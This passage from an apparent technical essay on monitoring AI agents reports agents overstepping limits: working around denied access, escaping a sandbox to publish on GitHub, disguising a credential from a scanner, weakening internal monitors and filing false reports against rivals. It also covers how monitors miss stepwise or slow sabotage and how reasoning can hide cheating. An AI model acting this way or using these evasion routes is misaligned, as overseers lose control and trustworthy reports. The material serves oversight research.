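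Overall agreement can be high even when people do not confirm many of the failures the judge reports. On criteria about safety, the judge and the people agreed on 91 of 101 decisions, again 90%, but the people confirmed only 10 of the judge's 17 reported failures. Violations are usually rarer in real traffic than in such a sample, so an even smaller share of the alerts there may be genuine.

People disagree with each other, so a model judge can't realistically be expected to agree with them perfectly. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had six people label violations in single responses by language models. The judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time, and they agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a judge read whole runs of agents that operate a phone, and its kappa with each of four people was at least 0.64. If two accountants can't agree on whether an invoice for "consulting"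 is suspicious, the firm should clarify what counts as suspicious before it concludes that the monitor is wrong.

### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

By March 2026, OpenAI had been running a monitor of this kind on its own coding agents for five months. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the monitor uses GPT-5.4 Thinking and reads the full session: instructions, messages, the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. It reviews each session within 30 minutes of the session ending and assigns a category and a severity. People see only the sessions that look problematic, so they read less of their colleagues' work.

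In five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many because staff were provoking misconduct as a test. No real conversation reached the highest level, which covers conduct such as coherent scheming. Less than 0.1% of the traffic went unmonitored, mainly in local or custom set-ups.

In one useful alert, such a system flagged an agent that had received the message "Access is denied" and tried several ways around the restriction, including building something in small steps so that no step looked suspicious. The agent eventually switched to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged the behaviour and changed them, which made similar incidents rarer but did not end them.

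The figures don't show how many violations the monitor missed. OpenAI reports that the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported themselves, and found others, but employees report only what they notice. Suppose the agents had committed 200 violations and employees had noticed and reported the 20 most obvious. A monitor that caught those 20 and 60 of the others would flag everything the employees reported and still miss 120. Similarly, the absence of alerts at the highest level could mean that no agent schemed or that the monitor did not recognise scheming.

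OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure the rate of missed cases in real traffic. The monitor did perfectly in a separate test in which an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI considers that test easier than real use in several ways. The small gap in coverage also matters, because 0.1% could be up to 20,000 runs if "tens of millions" means 20 million, and unusual set-ups may well have unusual faults.

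### Judging the sequence instead of the step

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that can work on one problem for a very long time. Earlier models usually stopped when a restriction got in their way, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, staff told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment, then published the results on GitHub, following a benchmark's instructions instead.

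In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a credential, so the model handled it in a form that the scanner did not recognise. Each step could look acceptable on its own, but the whole sequence was meant to get past the scanner. The model stated this purpose in its comments and reasoning, so a monitor that read all of them would have had a good chance of catching it. The problem is simpler at the invoice firm, where N1 lets a worker split an unapproved invoice into two payments of 4,000 euros.

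OpenAI paused access to the model because its pre-deployment tests had missed this behaviour. It then built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reads the whole run as it develops. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct and that all the missed cases were of low severity. It does not give the number of situations, the detection rate or the false alarm rate. It says the model did not always misbehave again in the replays, which makes any rate harder to compute.

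The severity ratings are also debatable. In one of the missed cases, the model tried to log in to other employees' machines without a good reason. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. A reviewer who rated attempts by their likely effect might not have rated the command low severity. Since OpenAI built the safeguards in response to these incidents, the replay provides little evidence of how well they work against other kinds of misconduct. OpenAI has seen no serious circumvention since it restored access, but it relies partly on the monitor being evaluated to detect it.

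### Long traces and missing comparisons

Language models tend to overlook things in the middle of a long text. Dubois and colleagues suggest dividing long traces into parts, but note that some signals require the full context. For example, a monitor that sees the two 4,000-euro payments in separate parts could approve both.

A better approach may be to carry selected information from one part to the next. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, cites an experiment by Hills and colleagues on attacks that an agent spreads over several code changes. A monitor that tracked suspicious links between the changes did substantially better than monitors that were simply given more of the history. Combined with other monitors, it reduced the share of gradual attacks that went undetected from 93% to 47%.

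NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a system, presented by OpenAI on 29 October, that divides the reading between several programs. A reviewer model examines an agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs the sequence of events from the available transcripts. This saves computing time, but the investigator would miss a gradual departure that the reviewer never flagged. In OpenAI's replay of July's Hugging Face incident, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their isolated environment. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news article, notes that no independent validation of this replay has appeared.

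Some questions can't be settled by reading one trace, however carefully. To find out whether a worker behaves better when it believes that someone is watching, the firm has to compare two runs. Xu gives a limit for any monitor that reads a single trace:

```
balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + 1/2 × TV
```

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of violating traces that the monitor blocks and the share of compliant traces that it approves, so guessing gives 50%. Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the two kinds of traces differ statistically. It is 0 if they are statistically identical and 1 if no trace could belong to both kinds. At a TV of 0.5, no monitor can exceed 75% balanced accuracy.

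Xu tested nine models on conversations in which an assistant states a personal detail that may have leaked from another customer's data. When the leaked value was obviously the wrong kind of information, such as a blood group given as a delivery address, a 20-line program scored 100%, but the models averaged only 60.9%. Telling them to check whether the value was the right kind raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. A specific rule therefore helps a model much more than a general request to look for leaks. The models were fairly old (they included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4), and newer ones may need less prompting.

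When the leaked value looked just like the customer's own data, the models scored no better than chance, as the formula requires. Asking them to imagine a second run didn't help, and they scored 50.4%. They scored 90.0% when given a real second run with changed data and a rule for comparing the two. The invoice firm could do something similar by rerunning an invoice in a test environment with one detail changed, such as an added note saying that an auditor will read the trace.

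### Disagreement between judges and shared blind spots

A model can reach different verdicts on the same text. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a judge agreed with itself 86% of the time across repeated trials, while different judges agreed with each other 76% of the time. Asking the same model several times and taking the majority verdict reduces random variation but does not remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first.

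*BabelJudge* (2026) describes further biases that arise when judges compare agents' traces. Judges may prefer the longer trace even if the extra steps add nothing. They may also miss a call to a tool that doesn't exist, or a wrong value passed to a tool, which for the invoice firm could be one incorrect digit in an account number. The firm should therefore leave N2 to the ordinary program from the previous section and use the model for norms that require judgement.

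A monitor may also share the agent's blind spots, especially if both use the same model. Suppose a supplier writes on an invoice that the finance director has already approved it. An agent that treats the claim as true will pay, and a monitor that reads the same claim may also treat it as true. In *iOSWorld*, the verdicts of a judge from Google's Gemini family on 32 runs of GPT-5.4 Mini matched people's slightly better than those of a judge from the agent's own family. This is the expected result, but the sample is too small to show much.

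Dubois and colleagues suggest using several different models and having people review the cases where the models disagree. This would not help if all the models accepted the supplier's sentence as true, so the monitor should also receive the entry from the approval system, or a note that there is none. Kirgis and colleagues answer the broader worry that every judge needs another judge. They argue that looking for a specific behaviour in a fixed text is far easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a competent judge. This seems right for narrow questions, but less so when the agent and monitor share a mistaken assumption. The argument also assumes that the agent does not interfere with the monitor, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports two cases in October 2026 in which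 agents did.

### How far to trust written reasoning

OpenAI's monitors read the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. Other firms may not be able to do this. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic offers customers the raw reasoning, a summary or neither, while OpenAI's reasoning models provide only summaries. The invoice firm's monitor might therefore be reading another model's summary of the agent's reasoning.

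Raw reasoning can also be misleading. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a study of school mathematics, found that correct answers often come with invalid reasoning, and more often on harder problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites results from a benchmark called MonitorBench, in which the reasoning revealed more when an extra condition shaped the steps towards the answer than when a planted hint mainly affected the answer itself. A worker that has to plan how to split a payment will therefore probably write the plan down, but if it just prefers one of two suppliers, its reasoning may not show why.

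Training can make the problem worse. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which penalising bad reasoning produced models that still cheated but wrote harmless-looking reasoning. The invoice firm should therefore not choose configurations by how harmless their reasoning looks.

In March 2026, OpenAI had evidence that its models could hardly disguise their reasoning if they tried. Researchers had told models to control their reasoning, for example by avoiding the word "chromosome" while reasoning about a genetics question. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long.

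The evidence has since become less favourable. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI found "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Astra can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind considers Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though it still finds the reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

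OpenAI accepts that this threatens its method. In a passage quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, it warns that if later models decline in the same way, it would soon have much less confidence that its current monitors can detect many forms of misconduct. It is investigating alternatives that examine activity inside the model instead of the text. Its October system already includes small classifiers of this type, and it sends the reviewer model a random 5% of the activity they clear, in case they missed something. But NDTV Profit reports that internal coding traffic and the training runs of OpenAI's most advanced models skip these classifiers and go straight to the reviewer, which relies partly on written reasoning.

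Davies and Bearman list five conditions for this kind of monitoring to work. The model must need written reasoning for complex tasks, people must be able to read that reasoning, it must match what the model computes, the monitor must catch harmful conduct, and the monitor must do better with the reasoning than with the actions alone. No developer publishes figures on all five, although each condition has been reported on by at least one developer.

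The invoice firm can test the last condition by giving its monitor the same labelled runs with and without the reasoning. If the monitor finds 80 of 100 violations with the reasoning and 78 without it, less informative reasoning would barely affect detection. If it finds only 40 without the reasoning, a new model version whose reasoning reveals less could halve the detection rate, and the firm would see only a drop in alerts.

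## Comparing an agent with its own past

The baseline records how many alerts, tool calls, messages and payments the firm should expect on an ordinary day. Without these figures, the firm won't notice a sudden change. A sudden drop in alerts, for example, could mean that the agents are behaving better or that the monitor is missing more.

### Features, spread and window

The firm starts by choosing features, which are quantities that a program can compute from a day's traces. For worker-23, the baseline might look like this:

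| Feature | Mean of the daily figures | Standard deviation | What a change could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per run | 12.0 | 0.4 | More: workers are struggling with scans or doing something extra |
| Runs that consult the register before paying | 99.8% | 0.05 points | Fewer: workers copy the account number from the invoice |
| Messages per run | 2.1 | 0.1 | More: the instructions are unclear |
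| Supplier records read per run | 1.3 | 0.1 | More: somebody is collecting bank details |
| Money paid per day | 11 million euros | 1.5 million | More: workers pay some invoices twice |
| Instances that workers start per day | 3 | 2 | More: an edit has led workers to copy themselves |

The standard deviation measures how far a day's figure typically lies from the mean. If the figures follow a bell curve, about 99.7% of them fall within three standard deviations of the mean.

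The firm has to compute this spread from daily means. If single runs varied by 4 calls and were independent of each other, the mean of 10,000 runs would vary by only 0.04. The actual figure is ten times higher because the days differ, for example when many suppliers send scans at the end of the month. Limits based on 0.04 would raise an alarm on about three days out of four.

The window is the period from which the firm computes the baseline. With 30 days, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 13%, and with 100 days by about 7%. A longer window takes longer to fill and includes older behaviour.

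Counts alone miss many attacks. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tested detectors trained on harmless and attacked agent sessions. Their scores are AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random attacked session as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. A detector that used only tool names, response lengths and a hash of the arguments scored 0.64. With embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as lists of numbers, it scored 0.917, and a simpler type of model reached 0.975.

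Most of the attacks replaced a value or falsified a tool's response without changing the sequence of calls. A worker that pays the wrong account may likewise make its usual twelve calls. Even when given the content, one of Zavrak's detectors caught only 37% of the 57 test attacks that changed just a tool's input. The firm should rely on N2 for account numbers.

### A drift test on tool calls

Suppose an unnoticed change raises the mean number of tool calls from 12.0 to 12.4 per run, and the daily figure has a standard deviation of 0.4. The simplest test raises an alarm when a day's figure is more than three standard deviations from the old mean, so above 13.2 or below 10.8. After the change, 13.2 is still two standard deviations above the new mean. A day's figure exceeds it with a probability of about 2.3%, so the alarm takes about 44 days (1/0.023) on average.

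A cumulative sum (CUSUM) adds up small deviations until they become conspicuous:

```
z = (day's mean − 12.0) / 0.4
S = max(0, previous S + z − k)
alarm if S > h
```

The allowance k is what the test subtracts each day so that ordinary variation doesn't accumulate, and h is the threshold. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the first ten days after the change might go like this:

| Day | Tool calls per run | z | z − 0.5 | S |
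|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 12.2 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 12.6 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 12.3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 12.1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| 6 | 12.7 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 3.00 |
| 7 | 12.4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| 8 | 12.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 4.25 |
| 9 | 12.3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4.50 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 5.50 |

The CUSUM raises an alarm on day 10, although no single day's value came near 13.2. A second sum, with the sign of z reversed, detects decreases.

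JMP, a statistics software company, publishes average waiting times for both tests. Converted into tool calls, they are:

| New mean | Three-standard-deviation rule | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 12.0 (no change) | 370 days | 465 days |
| 12.1 | 281 days | 139 days |
| 12.2 | 155 days | 38 days |
| 12.3 | 82 days | 17 days |
| 12.4 | 44 days | 10.4 days |

The first row gives the average time between false alarms. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* also gives 465 for these settings. The CUSUM detects a change of this size about four times as fast and raises fewer false alarms.

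The firm could speed up the simple rule by lowering its limit to two standard deviations. It would then detect the change in about 6 days but raise a false alarm every 22 days. Lowering h also speeds up detection but causes more false alarms. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the change one wants to detect, which gives the shortest delay for a given rate of false alarms. However, a CUSUM with a small k is slow to detect large changes. If the mean jumped to 14.0, the simple rule would have a 98% chance of raising an alarm on the first day, while a CUSUM starting from zero would have a 31% chance. It makes sense to run both, although this causes some extra false alarms.

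These waiting times apply to one feature. With a CUSUM for each of the six features, the firm should expect a false alarm about every 78 days if the features vary independently. The figures also assume that each day's behaviour is independent of the previous day's, which is doubtful at the end of a month. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking for changes in the behaviour expected given the past. For instance, the firm could compare the last day of each month with the last days of earlier months.

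### Whose history counts

A worker instance has no past to compare it with, so the history, like the score, most naturally belongs to the configuration.

Pooling different models in one baseline works badly. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a detector for stolen data on 4,160 harmless sessions with 13 models, and 41.2% of the sessions triggered a false alarm. An agent that looks up a deadline in its memory and emails it to a colleague performs the same operations as one that leaks a secret. The false alarm rate also depended on how each model usually behaved.

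A configuration that runs only twenty times a day may take months to build a useful baseline. Until then, the firm can use a baseline from a group of similar agents, with wider limits. Comparing an agent with the group also helps to explain changes. If every configuration makes more calls on Tuesday, the supplier register is probably slow, whereas a change in worker-23 alone suggests a cause within worker-23.

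The firm's bank can't see configurations, so it can only compare payments with the history of the operator, here the firm. One faulty configuration might therefore go unnoticed among the others. But an operator's history continues through every update.

### What an update does to the baseline

Some changes are easy to predict. If the firm tells workers to check each supplier's tax number, the mean should rise from 12 calls to about 13, and comparing it with the old baseline would soon raise an alarm. The firm should write down the expected effect beforehand, so that a rise to 15 would still be a reason to investigate.

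A new kind of task can look like a fault. Suppose the firm starts to process credit notes, which take 20 calls each and make up 5% of runs. The mean rises to 0.95 × 12 + 0.05 × 20 = 12.4, although the handling of invoices has not changed. Separate baselines for invoices and credit notes solve this. Zavrak found a related problem in tests of detectors. When the same tasks appeared in both training and test data, the AUROC of the detector without content rose from 0.64 to 0.90, apparently because it had learned which tools each task uses.

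Model updates are harder, because the firm may not know about them. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) explains that providers change model weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure without changing the address customers call. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a test by Kirgis and colleagues (not from their paper on log analysis) in which they queried ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name. Within two months, the balance of harmful to helpful conduct in long conversations had reversed.

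Even a model with a dated name may change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports repeating an experiment with "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". A measure of the coupling between the evaluating model and the agents it judged averaged 1.176 in May and was exactly zero in all eight June runs. According to the paper, a silent update is the only plausible explanation. But a fault in the experiment's software could also produce eight exact zeros, so this case is weak evidence that dated versions change.

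To test for such changes, the firm can reprocess a fixed set of old invoices with each new version, and once a week in case of unannounced updates. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests for which two versions choose a different outcome, such as paying or asking for approval. Some disagreement is normal even between runs of the same version, which disagreed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time in a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by Chen, Zaharia and Zou.

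Suppose the firm has 500 old invoices, and two runs of the old version differ on 15 of them, or 3%. If the new version differs from the old one on 60, or 12%, the update has almost certainly changed something. People should then read the 60 cases, since the new outcomes may be better. They need to check the account numbers separately, because the outcome is "pay" even when the money goes to the wrong supplier.

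*Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a strict way to restart a baseline. The operator suspends the agent, discards the old baseline and the recent runs collected for comparison, builds a new baseline, and reinstates the agent only after it passes validation. At the invoice firm, this would stop 10,000 payments a day. If the old version is still available, the firm could keep using it while the new one processes 1,000 invoices from each of the past 30 days in a test environment. This gives 30 daily figures from as many runs as the agent does in three ordinary days, although test conditions may differ from real ones.

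After a silent update, the old version may no longer be available. A reasonable guess for the date of the change is the last day on which S was zero. Runs since that day can form the new baseline once somebody has checked them. The firm can also restart the CUSUM at 2.5 instead of zero, because problems are more likely just after a change. According to SigmaXL, another statistics software company, this cuts the average delay in detecting a change of one standard deviation from 10.4 to 6.4 days, but false alarms come every 430 days instead of every 465.

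### Fingerprints, expected patterns and edited files

Three works from 2026 apply the idea of a baseline in different ways. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi et al., 2026) proposes a way to detect when someone has secretly replaced the model behind a known agent. The agent's behavioural fingerprint is a set of measurements, such as response time, refusal rate and average trade size, taken over a window. The system raises an alarm if any measurement differs from its baseline by more than a set tolerance. In the paper's invented example, a trading agent's response time has a mean of 200 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 15, and the tolerance is three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds. A reading of 280 raises an alarm, but 230 would not.

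Ramil and colleagues prove that the method detects every replacement that pushes at least one measurement beyond its tolerance. This follows almost directly from the definition of the alarm, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows which real attacks meet the condition. They did not test the method on agents. The speed of detection also depends heavily on the averaging window. If the fingerprint used a plain 30-day average, a replacement that raised the response time from 200 to 280 milliseconds would take 17 days to trigger the alarm.

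*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) presents an evaluation framework, developed in an Indian government internship programme, that includes an integrity score for unnecessary changes in an agent's planning, tool use or order of steps. It gives the example of an agent that consults a weather tool before finding a flight, although it normally goes straight to the flight tool. The score measures how far a run departs from the benchmark's expected pattern, which is someone's judgement of a good run, so it needs no record of the agent's past runs.

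The paper tests five models on nine tasks, once each. Integrity counts for 6% of an overall trust score, but an integrity score below 30 caps the total at 30. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest average total, at 95.1, but it also judged every run. The paper doesn't list the integrity scores, which makes it hard to tell how well they work. Worryingly, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91 and 90 overall on a trip-planning task that contained no attack, yet the framework classified both as complying with an unsafe instruction and named integrity as the main cause.

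*Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (Leshin, Shah and Timmis, 2026) examines changes in an agent's files before they affect its conduct. Many agents read "skill files", text instructions for particular jobs, and some agents edit these files themselves. The method computes embeddings of a file before and after an edit and takes the difference between them. From labelled examples, a linear model learns which direction of change makes an agent more likely to seek sensitive data, then uses that direction to score new edits.

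Leshin and colleagues started from 63 public skills and wrote 68 edited versions that clearly increased or decreased this trait. The model got the direction right for 91.2% of the edits (62 of 68), and its scores ranked them by severity in largely the same order as the labels (a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 is perfect). Simple keyword rules got 63.2% right, and GPT-5.4 got all of them right. For frequent checks, they favour their method because it is fast and always gives the same score for the same edit.

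The edits were artificial and each had a clear direction, so the test doesn't show how many false alarms routine edits would cause. The researchers recommend that a person review the first version of a new skill to set the baseline. They then add up the scores of later edits to track the trait over time. This total could be misleading because the method removes the size of each difference before scoring it, so several trivial edits might count as much as one serious edit.

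Scoring edits would also help the invoice firm, since it could stop a bad instruction before 10,000 workers read it the next morning. Given GPT-5.4's result, a firm with only a few edits a day should probably just have a strong model read them.

### Results on recorded runs

In *OpenClawBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 31,264 runs of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, on benchmark tasks with six different models. They labelled a run anomalous if the agent had, for example, ignored an error or changed something before resolving an ambiguity. Of the runs that passed their task, 9.3% were anomalous. The labels came largely from an automated process, whose labels matched people's on 280 of 300 runs.

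In the test data, 14.8% of runs were labelled anomalous. Models without special training flagged between 42% and 50% of runs. A small model trained on the labels flagged 18.2% of runs and found 81% of the anomalous ones. About a third of its alerts were wrong. Its F1 score was 0.729, against 0.427 for GPT-5.4. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports F1 scores between 0.88 and 0.94 on synthetic data.

At the invoice firm, a flag rate of 18.2% would mean 1,820 runs to review each day. The trained model also learned from labelled faults rather than from one agent's past, so a baseline without such labels may well do worse. In Zavrak's tests, first training the model on harmless sessions alone did not reliably improve results.

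### When the baseline misleads

Unusual conduct is often legitimate. *ADR* (2026) reports that analysts reviewing alerts from a detection system used at a company classified 34% as real, another 17% as real but harmless (mostly from the company's own security testers), and 49% as false. Many of the false alerts came from complicated but legitimate work, such as analysing a large collection of code.

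Separate baselines for different kinds of work would remove some of these alerts, but each would be based on fewer runs. The firm could also require a second sign of trouble, such as a broken norm, before it interrupts a worker. It would then not interrupt the worker with the handwritten invoice, but it would respond later to harmful conduct that no norm covers.

A baseline can also make bad conduct look normal, as it does with the accounts department's late approvals. If the firm corrects this and workers start waiting for approvals, the old baseline will flag the correct runs. The firm should therefore check every run in a baseline against the norms, and have people read a random sample, before adopting it. The norm check takes little effort, but the reading takes staff time and can miss rare faults.

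Slow change is the hardest problem, because a baseline updated with recent conduct will come to include misconduct too. Suppose the mean number of tool calls per run rises by 0.002 a day and the firm always compares today with the previous 30 days. Today's expected mean is only 0.03 above the average for those days, less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so alarms are hardly more frequent than usual. After two years, workers make about 1.5 more calls per run. A CUSUM with the original baseline would probably raise an alarm within five months, but it would also do so if the calls had increased because suppliers had gradually started to send longer invoices.

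*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) demonstrates this dilemma in a simulation. Five agents asked each other questions and remembered the replies, while the correct answers to some questions changed over time. Fixed limits raised repeated false alarms, but limits based on the last 200 steps did not. One agent then sabotaged the group by giving meaningless replies, at a rate that rose to 75%. The moving limits clearly exposed the sabotage when the rate reached 75% within 10 steps. When the rise took 800 steps, the measurements stayed mostly within the limits, even though the other agents' answers became less accurate.

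They also prove, for a simplified model, that sufficiently slow sabotage can escape any moving baseline of this kind. A CUSUM has the same weakness if it takes its reference from recent data. They suggest running a CUSUM alongside the simple rule, since an attacker would then have to evade both. Their broader conjecture, that no monitor can both accept all legitimate change and detect every slow attacker, remains unproven.

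The invoice firm has some protection against slow change because its workers keep no memory between runs. Such change can come only from the invoices, the provider, repeated edits or the systems the workers use. The fixed set of 500 old invoices helps to separate these causes, because a gradual change in its results can't come from new suppliers. It would miss a worker that behaves differently when it detects a test. The firm could also keep the original baseline and have a named person approve every replacement after comparing it with both the original and last month's. That takes perhaps an hour a month, and it depends on the person looking into differences instead of approving replacements out of habit.

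## Turning verdicts into a running score

By the end of a day, the firm has 10,000 verdicts on worker-23 to combine into a score, which it can use to compare configurations and decide how closely to watch each one. The score should account for the number of runs as well as the share that were clean. Otherwise, a configuration with a single clean run would score 100% and rank above one with 9,999 clean runs out of 10,000.

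### The Beta score

The Beta score avoids this by adding a few imaginary runs to the real ones:

```
score = (a + v) / (a + b + v + f)
```

Here v is the number of clean runs, f is the number of runs with a violation, and a and b are the numbers of imaginary clean runs and imaginary violations.

The formula comes from Bayesian statistics. Suppose each run complies with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The firm describes its opinion of p before the first run, called the prior, with a Beta distribution, a curve whose height at p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1). The probability of seeing v clean runs and f violations in a given order is p^v × (1−p)^f. By Bayes' rule, the updated opinion is proportional to the product of these two expressions, p^(a+v−1) × (1−p)^(b+f−1). This is another Beta distribution, with a + v in place of a and b + f in place of b. The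 score is its mean, which for any Beta distribution is the first parameter divided by the sum of both.

With a = 2 and b = 1, a new configuration starts at 2/3. It reaches 0.923 after ten clean runs and 0.990 after a hundred. A prior of a = 20 and b = 10 also starts at 2/3 but reaches only 0.75 after ten clean runs. The firm should choose a large prior only if it has good reason for its opinion, for example from tests before deployment.

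The firm should store the counts along with the score. A configuration with 7 clean runs and no violations scores 0.9, and so does one with 898 clean runs and 99 violations. The first may turn out to be excellent, whereas the firm can be fairly sure that the second breaks a norm in about one run in ten.

### Forgetting, and why severe acts need their own trigger

Suppose worker-23 has 998 clean runs and then pays 400,000 euros into a stranger's account. With a = 2 and b = 1, its score falls from 0.999 to 1,000/1,002, or 0.998. This is a reasonable estimate of how often worker-23 complies, since one violation in 999 runs is a low rate, but the drop is too small to be of any use as a warning.

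One remedy is forgetting, which gives older runs less and less weight. Before adding each new verdict, the firm multiplies both counts by a factor such as 0.95. Over a long clean record, v approaches 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 and the score approaches 22/23, or 0.957. It can't rise further because the firm doesn't scale down the imaginary violation. After one violation, v is 19 and f is 1, so the score falls to 21/23, or 0.913.

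This drop is about forty times as large as the one without forgetting, but half of it disappears within 14 clean runs, or about two minutes for worker-23 if invoices arrive evenly around the clock. A weight of 0.9999 gives the score a memory of about 10,000 runs, but one violation then lowers it by only 0.0001. The firm can't get both a long memory and a large drop after one violation by adjusting the weight.

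It could instead count a severe violation as several ordinary ones. If the transfer of 400,000 euros counts as 50 violations, the score without forgetting falls to 0.951. But after 100,000 clean runs, the same transfer would again barely affect the score. Severe acts therefore need their own trigger. One payment to an account outside the register should stop all payments by worker-23, whatever its score. The score is better suited to lesser faults that become worrying when they accumulate, such as late approvals.

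### Scoring agents that report each other

The invoice firm can read all of its agents' traces. The operator of a platform shared by many companies' agents may have to rely on the agents to report each other. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, a paper from July, simulated this in three environments:

- **Social media:** Agents advertise products and earn votes from 64 simulated users. The norms come from Meta's advertising rules and forbid deceptive claims, among other things.
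- **Chatbots:** Two agents answer the same request and five simulated users choose the better answer. The norms come from OpenAI's usage policies and terms.
- **Fishing:** Agents fish in a shared lake that starts with 3,000 fish, and overfishing can ruin it for everyone. The norms come from a United Nations code for responsible fishing.

Half of the agents in each simulation were good and half were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made some of the bad agents by training a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments. They made others with one of three increasingly explicit prompts: an instruction to win at all costs, a hint about abusing the reports, or a direct order to abuse them. Each simulation ran for 15 rounds. Any agent could report another, and an agent that the platform removed earned nothing more. A language model judged which agents had actually broken a norm.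 It agreed with a more expensive judge on 81–89% of agents, and it more often missed violations than flagged false ones.

The bad agents broke norms and misused the reporting system. In the social media and chatbot environments, the agents trained on bad advice filed many false reports against competitors, although nobody had taught them to. Some wrote in their reasoning that a report could eliminate a rival. When every report led to the reported agent's removal, good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing environment, the agents trained on bad advice reported mostly accurately, probably because a neighbour who overfishes reduces everyone's catch.

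Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms for handling reports:

- **Naive** removes every agent that someone reports.
- **Checked** has a small language model verify each report first.
- **Backfire** also verifies each report, and removes the reporter if the report is false.
- **RepVote** gives each reporter a Beta score with a = 2 and b = 1. A report adds the reporter's score to a suspicion total for the accused, and verification starts only when the total reaches 2/3. One report from a newcomer is enough.
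- **EscRepVote** works like RepVote but lowers the score more with each further false report.

The score in the last two mechanisms measures how reliable an agent is as a reporter, not whether it complies with the norms. In the formula, v is the number of reports that the verifier confirmed and f is the number that it rejected. An agent that posts deceptive advertisements but never reports anyone keeps its score of 2/3. The invoice firm could use this kind of score to rate its monitors, by counting how many of each monitor's alerts people confirm, but it would need a separate score for worker-23.

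### Equal, heavier and escalating penalties

A dishonest reporter can protect its score by mixing true reports with false ones. To see how well the formulas resist this, take an agent with 10 valid and 10 false reports, and let each false report count k = 3 times as much as a valid one in the two stricter versions:

```
equal:       (2 + 10) / (3 + 10 + 10)                   = 12/23  = 0.52
heavier:     (2 + 10) / (3 + 10 + 3 × 10)               = 12/43  = 0.28
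escalating:  (2 + 10) / (3 + 10 + 3 × (1 + 2 + ... + 10)) = 12/178 = 0.07
```

In the escalating version, the first false report counts as 3, the second as 6 and the tenth as 30. At 0.07, the agent would have to report the same rival ten times before the platform checked anything.

The scores diverge as reports accumulate. With 100 valid and 100 false reports, the score is 0.50 under equal penalties, 0.25 under heavier ones and 0.007 under escalating ones. Ye and Steinhardt prove that if an agent lies at a constant rate, its score settles at a fixed value under equal or heavier penalties but falls towards zero under escalating ones. They also calculate how many lies an agent can tell while keeping its score at 2/3 or above. Their conditions allow 100 false reports out of 300 with equal penalties, 42 with heavier penalties and 9 with escalating ones.

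Escalation also penalises honest mistakes. A reporter that is right 95% of the time has a score of 0.20 after 1,000 reports, 50 of them false. If the invoice firm applied the escalating formula to compliance, a configuration with 10 violations in 10,000 runs a day would fall to 0.40 after 100 days, although 99.9% of its runs were clean. The simulations were too short to show this. A system that runs for months would have to combine escalation with forgetting.

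### What the simulations found

Ye and Steinhardt plotted the share of bad agents removed against the share of good agents removed, then divided the area under this curve by the area that random removal would give. A score of 1 is no better than chance, and higher is better. Each score is an average over eight simulations.

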